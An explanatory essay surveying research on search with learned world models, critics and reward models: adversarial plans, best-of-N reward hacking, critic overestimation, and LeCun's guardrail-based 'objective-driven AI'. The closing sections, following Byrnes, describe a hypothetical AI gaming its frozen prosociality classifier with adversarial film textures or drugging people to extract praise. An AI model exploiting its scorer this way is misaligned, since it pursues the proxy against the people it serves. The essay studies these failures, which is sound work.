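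The check only has to change how the plans rank, which happens when the adversarial plan's extra mismatch, multiplied by λ, exceeds its advantage in predicted cost. With the check, success on Wall after all 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. This added 0.2% to planning time and didn't require the retraining on adversarial trajectories that other researchers have used. Success also rose from 64% to 79% on Cube, and from 56% to 94% on Wall with MPPI and JEPA-WM.

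The check brought no significant gain for the six combinations that had lost few problems, and with JEPA-WM on Push-T success fell from 67% to 52%. Replanning also makes the check less necessary. When the agent could plan a second time from a fresh observation, CEM on Wall solved 88% of problems without the check and 89% with it. However, the standard procedure for that test stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans begin to get worse. On Cube, the check still helped with replanning, raising success from 70% to 81%.

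### Whose errors were they?

These planners score plans by distance in a learned representation, not with a critic. On Wall, the problem is mostly in the world model's predictions, and Tian and colleagues traced it to the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the recorded images but only one in the recorded positions. The world model learned both, so it predicted only half the actual change in position for each action. The planner then found plans that seemed to end at the goal but used oversized actions.

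Fine-tuning DINO-WM on corrected positions raised the same planner's success rate to 82% with the same number of rounds, and cut its adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. Fine-tuning on the original positions hardly helped. So most of the headline result comes from mislabelled data, which the world model learned accurately and which caused nothing unusual in its validation loss. The paper gives no such explanation for Cube or Reacher.

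Comparing predicted and true cost also couldn't have revealed a bad critic, since both costs use the same distance function. A gap between them can come only from errors in the predicted state. If the distance function is misleading, the true cost is misleading too.

Other experiments separate prediction errors from faults in the distance used for scoring. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) executed all the candidates from a planner's last round and checked how good the top-scored one really was. They report a regret that is 0 if the top-scored candidate is always the best and 1 if it is no better than a random pick. They then rescored each candidate using the image it really led to, which removed prediction errors. For JEPA-WM in a maze, regret fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all the fault was in the predictions. On Push-T it fell only from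 0.58 to 0.53, so the fault was mostly in the distance. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports a test on TwoRoom that replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself. Success with the plain distance fell by 5 to 8 points, so perfect predictions did not make up for a faulty distance.

A critic that replaced the distance would receive the same predicted states, so its scores would be affected by the predictor's errors as well as its own. Tian and colleagues' experiment can't show how large the critic's own errors would be.

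### When a longer search helps

Zhang and Li also compared a small search of 320 action sequences with the standard search of 9,000. The larger search was better in all six combinations of model and task. On Push-T, a single plan from JEPA-WM succeeded in 12.5% of trials after the small search and 67.4% after the large one. On Wall, the success rate rose from 16.0% to 64.6% for a version of DINO-WM trained by the makers of JEPA-WM.

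This doesn't contradict the peak at round 11. A planner can do far better after 30 rounds than after a very short search and still do worse than it did halfway, and testing only two search sizes can't reveal a peak between them. The score also became less useful for choosing among candidates. After the small search, the top-scored candidate succeeded much more often than a random one from the same round, but after the large search, the two were within about three points of each other. By then, the score had already guided the search to a good region.

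If the planner replans often, it may need very little search. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest search that would do about as well as the full one. It ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full search, depending on the model and task. Sometimes the smaller search did better. INTACT, a planner that starts from a learned policy's suggestion, solved 85% of Reacher trials with the full search and 100% with 3.3% of it. A short search probably stays closer to that suggestion. But with another model on Push-T, cutting the search to about a quarter lowered success from 95% to 89%.

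In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) changed the length of only one search per episode. Nine of 16 trials succeeded with 4 updates to the plan, eight with 8 updates, and seven with 12. Both additional failures came from the same scene, so this is very weak evidence that longer searches make plans worse, although in both cases the plan that failed had a lower predicted cost than the one that succeeded.

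### A score with a learned value at the end

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tested planners whose score does include a critic. As in TD-MPC2, the planner adds the critic's value for the last simulated state to the predicted rewards. A simulated robot has to reach a series of goals without touching hazards. Younger trained all the networks only on recorded data.

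The study compares CEM and MPPI with successive convexification, a gradient-based method. This method approximates the planning problem around the current plan by a simpler one that a standard solver can solve exactly, moves to the solution, and repeats this up to 40 times. Younger's main version starts from a plan found by a small MPPI search. Younger measured the planner's optimism for each executed plan by subtracting the discounted return that the robot went on to receive from the return the planner had predicted.

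| Steps simulated | Optimism, lowest to highest planner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 | 2.41 to 2.56 |

Every planner overestimated its return by about 2, a large error given that Younger's own method earned about 1.3 per episode on the easier task. Some of this overestimation is deliberate. Younger trained the critic to estimate the value of the better actions in the data, by penalizing underestimates more than overestimates, so even a critic that worked as intended would predict a higher return than an average course of action earns.

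Optimism grew with the horizon, but the critic may not be the reason. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's value is multiplied by 0.90 after 10 steps and by 0.74 after 30, so if the critic overrated every state by the same amount, a longer horizon would reduce optimism. The growth could come from the predicted rewards, errors that accumulate in the simulation, or end states that the critic overrates more. It could also come from the comparison itself, because each horizon has a separately trained world model, and the figure for 10 steps averages over more models and tasks than the others.

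Younger found no evidence that the gradient-based method exploited the model more than sampling did. With a sampled start, its optimism was within the samplers' range at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above it at 30. This is some evidence against the worry that following a critic's slope leads to its errors. But six of the eight world models had a cap on how steeply the critic's output could change, which an ordinary critic does not have. The cap rules out steep ripples such as 0.01 × sin(1000x).

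An average optimism of 2 is also little evidence about which plan will be chosen, since an error shared by all candidates doesn't change the choice. More search had mixed effects on the robot's actual return, which is a more informative measure. At 10 steps, with 128 times as many samples, MPPI's return on the easier task rose from 0.87 to 1.15, while CEM's went from 0.98 to 0.94. At 20 steps, CEM earned 2.58 with 512 samples per round and about 1.41 with 95,040, the latter inferred from Younger's figures. That drop is large, but it is based on 30 episodes and has no confidence interval, and at 30 steps CEM's return barely changed.

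### Searching against a learned scorer alone

Bakshi and Bose come closest to isolating the scorer's effect. Their MPPI planner runs its plans in the true simulator, so its predictions are always right and only the score is learned. The score comes from a reward model trained on judgments, made by people or a program, of which of two recordings is better. This model scores each step of a plan, whereas a critic estimates the total reward after the plan ends. Bakshi and Bose made the planner favor high-scoring plans more strongly by lowering MPPI's temperature from 3 to 0.01.

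On a simulated running body called HalfCheetah, harder search lowered the true return from 480 to 262. When the planner used the true reward instead, the same change raised the return from 884 to 980, so the learned scorer caused the drop. The worst result came with a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons of a robot arm opening a drawer. The planner started from a policy copied from demonstrations, which alone opened the drawer in 10 of 10 trials. The drawer still opened in 20 of 20 trials with gentle search, but it never opened with hard search.

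The people agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they could decide. The trouble seems to come from the 55 pairs they couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When the researchers used only the decided pairs, also in true order, it never opened the drawer. A planner near its goal has to choose between plans that differ only slightly, and those are the cases where the people gave no preference.

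Harder search sometimes improves plans. On a window-opening task, it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392. On Hopper, a one-legged body, it made plans worse even with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and missed later falls. This control shows that the scorer did not cause the whole loss.

### Best of N

Keeping the highest-scored of N answers is the simplest form of search. It uses no world model, and the scores of earlier answers don't influence later ones. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that as N grows, the true quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and two theoretical papers from 2025 that explain why to expect it at large N.

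Recent measurements suggest that for language models the decline is real but uncommon at ordinary values of N. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions and programming, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scored eighth of the answers was no worse than average. All six exceptions were in programming. With Eurus-RM-7B, programming results were best at N = 2, and by N = 32 the share of correct programs had dropped by 5.9 percentage points. With three other reward models, including the very large Nemotron-340B, choosing by score was worse than choosing at random for every N above 1.

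Small changes can greatly shift the N at which accuracy peaks. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, accuracy showed no clear decline when the Tulu reward model saw each answer with its question. When the model saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6 points. Gui and colleagues caution that the input format also changed, so the missing question may not be the cause.

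*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-N as a contest between correct and incorrect answers for the highest scores. Most of the highest-scoring answers can be incorrect even if correct answers score higher on average. Suppose there are equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and both sets of scores are normally distributed. Correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 6 is then about 1,500 times as likely to be incorrect as correct.

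Khattar and colleagues sampled up to 75 short action sequences from a fixed robot policy and used a simulator with deliberate errors to choose among them. Over all 60 tasks, going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulator the share reached 49.8%, so search still helped on average despite the errors, but by about half as much. More search did harm in some groups of tasks, which they picked out because the effect was strong there. When the robot worked near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75. When the simulator had errors in the predicted positions of objects, the number of unsafe actions that it had classified as safe rose from 95 at 5 candidates to 161 at 75.

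### What decides whether a longer search hurts

For best-of-N, Gui and colleagues give an exact answer. Rank all possible answers to a question by score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of the answers at rank u. The expected quality of the chosen answer is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N uᴺ⁻¹ du

The factor N uᴺ⁻¹ is the probability density of the winner's rank, u. As N grows, the density concentrates at the top ranks, and at N = 64 the winner is above the 99th percentile about half the time. Whether adding one more candidate raises or lowers V depends mostly on whether Q rises or falls near rank 1 − 1/N. Gui and colleagues prove that if Q never falls, V never falls either. If Q rises and then falls, V can rise to one peak and then decline. A larger N therefore lowers V only if some higher-scoring answers are worse than the answers just below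 them.

CEM and MPPI are more complicated because each round of search changes the candidates. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from single rounds on Wall to see how much of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost. At round 10, 85% of the difference carried over, but at round 20 only 44% did. The early rounds remove the plainly bad plans. The survivors are more alike in true cost, so more of the difference between their predicted costs is error.

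Selecting plans for their scoring errors is harmless if the remaining plans are all about equally good. That may be why the top-scored plan after Zhang and Li's large search did as well as a random one. It becomes harmful when the search can still reach plans that score better but perform worse, such as those with oversized actions on Wall. Correcting the position labels removed those plans' scoring advantage, and the same 30 rounds of search then did almost no damage.

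For their learned scorers, Bakshi and Bose found that the true return within each task roughly follows

change in return = a·d − b·d²

where d measures how far the planner's weights have moved from treating all candidates equally (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Gao and colleagues also used). If a is positive, search helps up to d = a/2b and then begins to hurt. If a is negative, any search hurts. The sign of a depends on how well the scorer ranks the planner's own candidates. On the drawer task, with comparisons made by a program, a became positive at about 1,200 comparisons. On another task, sliding a plate, it was still negative at 2,000.

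A test with few candidates can't rule out a decline in plan quality with many. If a scorer goes wrong only on the top 0.1% of candidates, its errors can change the expected quality of the best of 32 by at most about 3% of the full range of quality. A sample of 9,000 random candidates will almost certainly include at least one from that top 0.1%.

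## Does experience correct the critic?

LeCun's rule, to fall back on reinforcement learning only when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome, works well for the robot that stacks plates. After three steps the stack stands at the edge of the table as predicted, so the world model was right. But nobody takes the stack away, and the next step alone adds 11 points of cost, more than the critic predicted for all the remaining steps. The robot stores this result, and the critic learns to predict a higher cost for tall stacks. If the stack had failed to appear, as with the cubes that RP1 wrongly predicted it had grasped, the world model would have needed adjusting instead of the critic.

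The correction worked because the bad estimate led the robot to the misjudged state. A planner seeks out states that its critic overrates, and visiting them supplies the missing data. It avoids states that the critic underrates, so it gathers no data there and those estimates stay wrong. Researchers have found large overestimates in TD-MPC2 that last through training, although one might expect a planning agent to remove its critic's overestimates over time and be left mostly with underestimates.

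### TD-MPC2's overestimates

During training, TD-MPC2's planner chooses the actions and the agent stores the results. The policy network can also act alone, and the critic is meant to estimate the value of acting that way. To check these estimates, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, let the policy network act alone for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted return with the critic's estimate at the start of an episode.

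| Task | Numbers in one action | Critic's overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand (one-legged body) | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid walking over slides | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

On the running task, the critic's estimate was almost 23 times the true value. In the tasks with many motors, the estimates did not tend to get closer to the true values as training went on.

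Lin and colleagues measured the error in a way that makes it easy to see. They made the comparison at the start of an episode, where errors accumulate because temporal-difference learning passes them back from later states to earlier ones. The percentages are also large because the policy network performs badly on these tasks, and when the true value is close to zero, even a moderate error is many times larger than that value.

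### How the error survives

The planner produces the training data, but the critic learns the value of following the policy network. The critic's training target includes an estimate of the next state's value, which assumes that the policy network chooses the action there. Using the planner's choice instead would require a search for every training example, and each search takes 9,216 calls to the world model. An error in the critic can therefore persist.

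1. The planner acts, and the agent stores the states, actions and rewards.
2. The critic trains on these records. Its targets depend on what the policy network would do next, which may be something that the planner has never done.
3. For such an action there is no recorded outcome, so the target contains the critic's own untested guess.
4. The policy network trains to choose the actions that the critic rates highest. By the optimizer's curse, it moves towards actions whose guesses are too high, and those guesses enter the next targets.
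5. The critic scores the ends of the planner's next plans. The planner chooses among them, and its choice determines the next data.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a world of six states, two of which are endings. The numbers here are illustrative. The good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 3, but the critic's estimate for the bad one is 12. From the left start, the agent can reach the good ending through a state with a reward of 4, or the bad ending through a state with no reward. From the right start, it can go directly to the good ending, or through the same no-reward state to the bad one. The planner simulates one step and relies on the critic for the rest.

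| Start | Ending | Reward for the simulated step | Critic's estimate of the rest | Planner's score | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Good | 4 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Left | Bad | 0 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Right | Good | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Right | Bad | 0 | 12 | 12 | 3 |

As long as episodes begin on the left, the planner chooses the good ending. It predicts 14 and gets 14, so LeCun's rule leaves the critic unchanged, and the data never include the bad ending. The first time an episode begins on the right, the planner scores the bad ending 12 and the good one 10, so it chooses the bad ending and gets 3.

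An agent with no planner, moving to whichever next state the critic rated highest, would have chosen wrongly on the left in its first episode and earned 3 instead of 14. That return would have corrected the critic's estimate. The planner avoided the mistake, so its data did not expose the error. Lin and colleagues describe this as a delay, since one bad episode from the right start is enough to correct the estimate. But a humanoid with 61 numbers to set at every step has a vast number of states that a poor policy network would visit and a good planner never would.

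*Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) also traces the trouble to a critic that learns from one way of acting while search produces another. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of search by adding TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, a similar agent that normally acts through its policy network alone. MR.Q got worse, although its world model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, which gains a lot from planning. They found that the critic's overestimates appeared when the planner took over data collection, and they counter this by using the lowest of several critics' estimates.

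### What the two bounds say

Lin and colleagues prove two bounds. The first limits how far the planner's results can fall short of the best possible ones. This limit rises with the critic's largest error, but a longer horizon makes that error count for less because simulated rewards make up more of the score. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's error counts for about a third as much at a horizon of three steps as it would if the agent simply followed the critic, and about a tenth as much at ten steps. A longer horizon also makes the world model's errors count for more.

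This bound shows designers the direction of the effect but gives almost no information about its size. At three steps, it multiplies the critic's largest error by about 1.3 million, while no policy's value can exceed 100 times the largest reward.

The second bound limits the gap between the planner's results and the policy network's. The limit for one round of training is a sum that includes the previous round's gap and the previous round's critic error, each multiplied by a large number. The multiplier for the previous gap is about 66 at a horizon of three steps and 199 at a horizon of one. Errors can therefore accumulate from round to round without violating the bound. Lin and colleagues conclude that one should always expect a fairly large gap, but the bound only allows such a gap and doesn't show that one will occur. They acknowledge that the bound is very loose.

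Their experiment is better evidence that the critic's error accumulates. They trained TD-MPC2 on the running task for two million steps, once with a horizon of one step and once with three. With one step, the error grew almost linearly, without levelling off. With three, it grew faster at first and then slowed. Both versions still heavily overestimated value at the end, but the three-step version performed better.

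Designers can't just keep lengthening the horizon, even with a perfect world model. Chang and colleagues describe a corridor where one of ten actions leads forward at each step and the other nine lead to a dead end. If a planner tries 1,000 random plans, it has a 63% chance of finding one that gets through three steps, but only a one in ten million chance of finding one that gets through ten. An agent with an accurate critic could walk the whole corridor by following the critic one step at a time. Long plans reduce dependence on the critic only if the search can find good ones, and in practice planners use the critic and the policy network to guide that search.

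### Training the policy network to stay near the planner

Lin and colleagues' remedy changes how the policy network learns. In their version, TD-M(PC)², it maximizes

Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)

Here Q is the critic's estimate, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy network gives to action a in state s, and the term with α keeps the actions varied. The new term, with β, penalizes the policy network for actions that the planner would hardly ever have taken; μ(a|s) is the probability that the planner gave to action a when it collected the data. The critic's targets then depend mostly on actions with recorded outcomes. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. The new term stays off until the critic's estimates pass a threshold, because constraining the policy early sometimes stopped the agent from exploring enough.

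The critic's estimates came much closer to the true values on all four tasks. On a benchmark of 14 humanoid tasks, excluding one with a different reward scale, average return at the end of training was more than twice TD-MPC2's. On seven other tasks with dog and humanoid bodies, the average gain was slight and came mainly from the dog tasks. Lin and colleagues also noticed that their humanoids moved cautiously, while TD-MPC2's made exaggerated movements.

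They then tried a version in which the policy network ignores the critic and only copies the planner's actions. It did nearly as well on the two tasks they tested, so most of the benefit seems to come from no longer training the policy network to seek high estimates. The remedy keeps errors from spreading through training, but it doesn't make the agent test them. In the six-state world, the critic would still value the bad ending at 12 until an episode began on the right.

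*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had used imitation from the start. Its agent, BMPC, trains its policy network to copy the planner and trains the critic to estimate the value of that network. The planner's choices for old states go out of date as the agent improves, so at every tenth update BMPC replans from 20 stored states and saves the new choices. On seven difficult dog and humanoid tasks, BMPC reached a good score in 90,000 steps on average, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

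Wang and colleagues also tested where the gain came from. TD-MPC2's results did not improve when the better policy network only supplied candidate plans, while the critic that ranked them still estimated the value of a weaker policy. They improved when the critic learned the value of the better network.

### Why the same critic can also underestimate

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) found errors in the other direction. They let BMPC's strong policy network control a running dog and asked several critics to estimate the returns. BMPC's own critic slightly overestimated them, but was quite accurate for the best episodes. The critic of a TD-MPC2 agent that had never used its planner in training gave estimates that were far too low and nearly the same for every episode. The critic of an ordinary TD-MPC2 agent, which had trained with its planner, also underestimated the returns, but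 by much less, and was quite accurate for the weaker episodes.

Both findings can be true of the same critic at the same time because they use different baselines. Lin and colleagues compared the critic's values with the returns of TD-MPC2's own policy network, while this test compared them with the returns of a much better policy. If the critic values a state at 50, and the weaker policy would get a return of 20 from there and the stronger one 80, the critic overestimates the first return and underestimates the second.

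Spieler and Behnke's other results give an idea of how much more the planner can earn than the policy network alone. With its planner, TD-MPC2 earned 136 points on the humanoid running task and 237 on the slides. Its policy network alone earned 8 and 14, so planning increased the return about 17-fold on both. Lin and colleagues' critic had put the policy network's value at almost 23 times the true value on the running task and about 8 times on the slides. If discounted values differ by the same factor as these returns, the critic overestimated even the planner's value on the running task but underestimated it on the slides. This is a rough comparison between separately trained agents, but it shows that a critic that overestimates the policy network's value by 746% need not overestimate the planner's.

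To compare plans, the critic should estimate the reward the agent will collect after the simulated steps by continuing to plan. This is usually more than its policy network would collect alone. But designers can't count on this difference to cancel the critic's errors, because Chang and colleagues report that a critic can overestimate the planner's results too. And if planning helps much more in some states than in others, even a critic that perfectly estimates the policy network's reward can rank the planner's options wrongly.

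The results differ even when the yardstick is the same. Spieler and Behnke also repeated Lin and colleagues' measurement on the running dog, and found that TD-MPC2 overestimated early in training, by less than Lin and colleagues had found, and underestimated by the end. They conclude that the mechanism may be more complicated than a systematic overestimate. Lin and colleagues had tested a trotting dog, so the task may account for some of the difference, but no one has yet explained the change of sign.

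The planner therefore has a mixed effect on the data. It takes the agent to good states that a weak policy network would never reach, so the critic learns their value. But it also keeps the agent away from the poor states that the policy network would reach, so the critic's estimates go unchecked there. The TD-MPC2 agent trained without its planner had small errors in valuing its own behaviour but performed badly, and an accurate critic of a poor policy is little help to a planner searching for better behaviour.

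### Penalizing disagreement

Disagreement among TD-MPC2's five critics can warn that their estimates are wrong. Spieler and Behnke gave BMPC five critics as well and compared episodes on the running-dog task. With the standard planner, episodes with more disagreement tended to have larger critic errors (rank correlation 0.68) and lower returns (−0.88). This result covers only one task, and disagreement can't reveal an error that all the critics share.

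*Beyond Policy Alignment*, from September 2026, uses this signal in an agent called PL-MPC. It starts from TD-M(PC)² and makes three changes.

- **Critic's targets.** Each target contains three rewards before the critic's estimate takes over, instead of one. With one reward per target, news of a fall reaches earlier states only one step at a time, over many updates. The agent uses recorded rewards as far as the training sample extends, and the world model's predictions after that.
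- **Planner's score.** The planner subtracts a penalty from the critic's value at the end of each plan. The penalty is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates, multiplied by a factor that rises towards 0.5 when disagreement is high by recent standards.
- **Policy network.** It copies the planner's actions more strongly when they come from episodes with high returns.

The two largest gains over TD-M(PC)² came on a task where a humanoid balances on an unstable board and one where it runs over hurdles. Average return rose from 98 to 387 on the board and from 199 to 466 over the hurdles. The standard deviations across training runs were 255 and 200, so some runs improved a lot and others hardly at all. On average the agent completed each task in 19% of episodes, whereas TD-M(PC)² never completed either.

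PL-MPC had a higher average return than TD-M(PC)² on eight of the 13 humanoid tasks and a lower one on the other five. The largest drops were on running, from 852 to 658, and on a difficult sitting task, from 821 to 635. Delaying the extra copying until later in training brought the sitting score back up to 805, so the penalty probably did not cause that drop.

Removing only the penalty cut the average return from 387 to 206 on the board and from 466 to 296 over the hurdles, which suggests that it helps on both. But 206 is still twice TD-M(PC)²'s return on the board, so the other two changes matter as well. Removing only the longer targets halved the return on the board but raised it over the hurdles, from 466 to 530. These comparisons are weak evidence because each version had only three training runs and the results varied widely. The researchers also did not measure the accuracy of the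 critic's estimates, so the higher returns don't establish that the critic became more accurate.

When Spieler and Behnke added a disagreement penalty to already trained TD-MPC2 agents, average scores fell on all three of their benchmarks. The largest drop came from a single task, reaching for a point in space, where the return fell from 5,037 to 399. On seven other humanoid tasks, the same penalty raised BMPC's average return from 289 to 370. A penalty can improve the ranking of plans only if the critics disagree more about bad plans than about good ones.

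A penalty can also prevent experience from correcting the critic's error. In the six-state world, suppose the critics agree about the good ending and disagree about the bad one. If their disagreement exceeds 4 points, the full penalty lowers the bad ending's score from 12 to below 10, and the agent chooses correctly from the right start. It then never visits the bad ending, so the critic's estimate stays at 12. This is harmless as long as the ending really is bad. If it were worth 15, the agent would keep avoiding the best option, and no failed plan would reveal the mistake.

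### Irreversible and invisible mistakes

All these agents learned in simulators, where a failure does little harm. Lin and colleagues trained theirs for two million steps, enough for 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. A simulated humanoid that falls off its board starts the next episode upright, and the critic has one more example of a bad state. Outside a simulator, the robot may break in the fall or injure someone. LeCun's rule applies only after a plan has failed, so it can't prevent the first failure of a given kind, and it is of little use where even one such failure is unacceptable.

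Designers can let the agent make its mistakes in simulation first. A robot arm trained with PL-MPC only in simulation fitted a real wrench onto a nut in 23 of 31 trials, compared with 19 of 31 for TD-M(PC)². But the critic can then learn only from failures that the simulator reproduces, so an error that causes failures only in reality will still be there when the agent is deployed.

Other mistakes produce no prediction error. The humanoid benchmark rewards every step on which the robot stays stable, so an agent can collect a substantial return without finishing the task. On the maze task, PL-MPC had the highest average return of the six agents compared, 353 points, but it never completed the maze. A critic that predicted those 353 points would be perfectly accurate, so under LeCun's rule the agent would have no reason to learn anything more.

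The household robot has the same problem with the half-full glass. It correctly predicts that taking the glass will leave one fewer item on the table. The critic learns from the written cost, which has no penalty for taking a half-full glass, so however often the robot does this, its experience will confirm that the plan was good.

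## Does an unchangeable written cost fix what the agent pursues?

The household robot keeps taking half-full glasses because nothing it learns can change its written cost. LeCun wants neither training nor outside modification to change the cost, so that the agent's behaviour doesn't drift. An agent that could train its own cost could, for example, easily lower it by making it output zero in every state.

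### LeCun's case

LeCun (2023) called the design "objective-driven AI" in slides for a talk at MIT. LeCun (2024) explained how it is supposed to make agents safe in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. He divides the written cost into a task cost, which measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, and guardrail costs, which he describes as immutable and which apply to every predicted state. A plan that clears the table by sweeping an arm past someone's face therefore scores badly even if the table ends up clean.

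The guardrails also apply at every level when an agent plans in stages. In LeCun's example, a trip from his New York office to Paris includes getting to the airport, which in turn includes going down to the street and finding a taxi. If the world model predicts several possible outcomes, the planner can judge a plan by the worst of them.

The rest of the argument is that the agent has no other way to act. In an August 2025 LinkedIn post, quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun proposed an architecture in which an AI can act only to achieve the goals that people set for it, "subject to guardrails". He contrasts this with chatbots, which developers fine-tune on examples of good answers. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that such examples can never cover everything, because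 a long tail of questions always falls outside the training set. A guardrail cost needs no example of the particular situation, because the planner computes it for each plan when choosing, including plans that nobody foresaw. He therefore says that these systems can be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

Designers can also test the cost function before the robot moves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent usually learns the cost of an action by taking it. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, stress that here the cost function is known, so the agent can compute the cost of a state it has only imagined. Engineers could likewise run the guardrails on thousands of recorded scenes and look for mistakes.

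LeCun compares the guardrails to instincts that evolution has hard-wired, such as the drive to protect one's children. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*, the examples in LeCun's post include subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

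### What stays fixed

The argument works well for the part of the score it covers. If the world model predicts that a plan will break a guardrail, nothing the critic has learned can lower that guardrail's value. But the guardrail is one term in a sum, and other terms can change.

In the 2022 design, the configurator adjusts the weights of the intrinsic terms to suit the task. Suppose swinging a knife near a person raises the guardrail cost by 50 and lowers the task cost by 30. At full weight, the robot waits for the person to move. At half weight, the guardrail adds only 25, so the robot swings the knife, even though the guardrail term is still as the designers wrote it. LeCun's word "immutable" may mean the guardrails' weights are fixed too, but the Harvard slides don't make this clear.

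The critic can have the same effect. If it wrongly predicts that swinging the knife will save another 30 later on, the total saving is 60 and the robot swings the knife even with the guardrail at full weight. A strict limit would prevent this by discarding every plan with a predicted violation. LeCun's phrase "subject to guardrails" suggests such a limit, but his slides describe a search that minimizes all the objectives together. Even a strict limit covers only the simulated steps. If a robot leaves a knife where a child will find it ten minutes later, a short simulation contains no violation, and only the critic's prediction could reflect the danger.

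LeCun's 2022 agent can also act without planning, and then it uses neither the world model nor the cost. Its policy network learns by copying the planner's choices, so the guardrails influence it only through training examples. LeCun sees the same weakness in chatbots. In his 2026 lecture, he describes his company's agents as working by search, which would avoid this weakness if they always planned. The 2022 paper includes the policy network because planning is slow and occupies the agent's only world model.

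Some of the social part of the cost may not be fixed. Dawid and LeCun write that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. The written cost gives the critic a fixed target, but the effective objective changes whenever the critic does.

### Byrnes's frozen classifier

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) asks what code designers would write for the cost, though he does not dispute that they can freeze it. LeCun suggests that an agent could find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. No sensor measures these things directly, and LeCun discusses them in only a few phrases. Byrnes therefore guesses how engineers might code them and invites LeCun to correct him.

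1. A robot records video while it does whatever it likes, such as flailing around at random.
2. People rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether people nearby are joyful, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain.
3. The engineers combine the answers into one score, with pain counting against the others.
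4. A neural network learns to predict this score for any frame.
5. The engineers freeze the network and place it inside the intrinsic cost, next to terms such as damage to the robot.

Byrnes calls the network the Prosociality Score Model. It is a classifier in the loose sense that it judges what a picture shows. A high score lowers the intrinsic cost, so the planner looks for plans that raise the score. The engineers chose the five questions, but they can't tell from the questions how the network will score a new scene.

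The questions themselves may be wrong. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip so that they praise it in their delirium. A classifier that had learned the questions perfectly would score this scene as highly as possible. He expects some failure of this kind, though not necessarily this one. As with the half-full glass, the written cost would omit something people care about.

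His main argument concerns two networks that have to work in situations unlike their training data. The classifier has to judge new perceptions, and the critic has to judge new plans.

In the example for the classifier, the AI gets good scores from watching films of happy people, because the classifier reacts to them as it does to real people. The AI starts making its own films and, while adjusting the settings in the editing software, finds that certain textures push the score far higher than any real scene does. It then plays a film with those textures in a loop. The textures are an adversarial example, an input that happens to trigger a large error in a network.

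An AI that can invent new technology has a huge range of possible actions, some of which would change the world in ways unlike anything in its experience. If the critic wrongly predicts a very low cost for one of them, a search for low-cost plans will tend to find it. People would call this exploiting a flaw in the critic, but Byrnes writes that it would look to the AI like a brilliant idea that nobody had thought of.

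Some invented numbers show how the two errors interact. Suppose all the cost comes after the simulated steps, so the planner relies on the critic alone.

| Plan | Cost that human raters would give | Frozen classifier's cost | Critic's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to cook dinner | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Play the textured film in a loop | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Carry out the strange plan | 90 | 90 | 5 |

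The planner first chooses the strange plan, which has a forecast cost of 5. The actual cost is 90, and the critic learns from the failure. The planner then chooses the film. Its forecast of 10 is correct, so nothing in the agent's experience counts against the choice. A more accurate critic would only have led the agent to the film sooner. Freezing the classifier keeps it from drifting, but also prevents anyone from correcting its mistakes.

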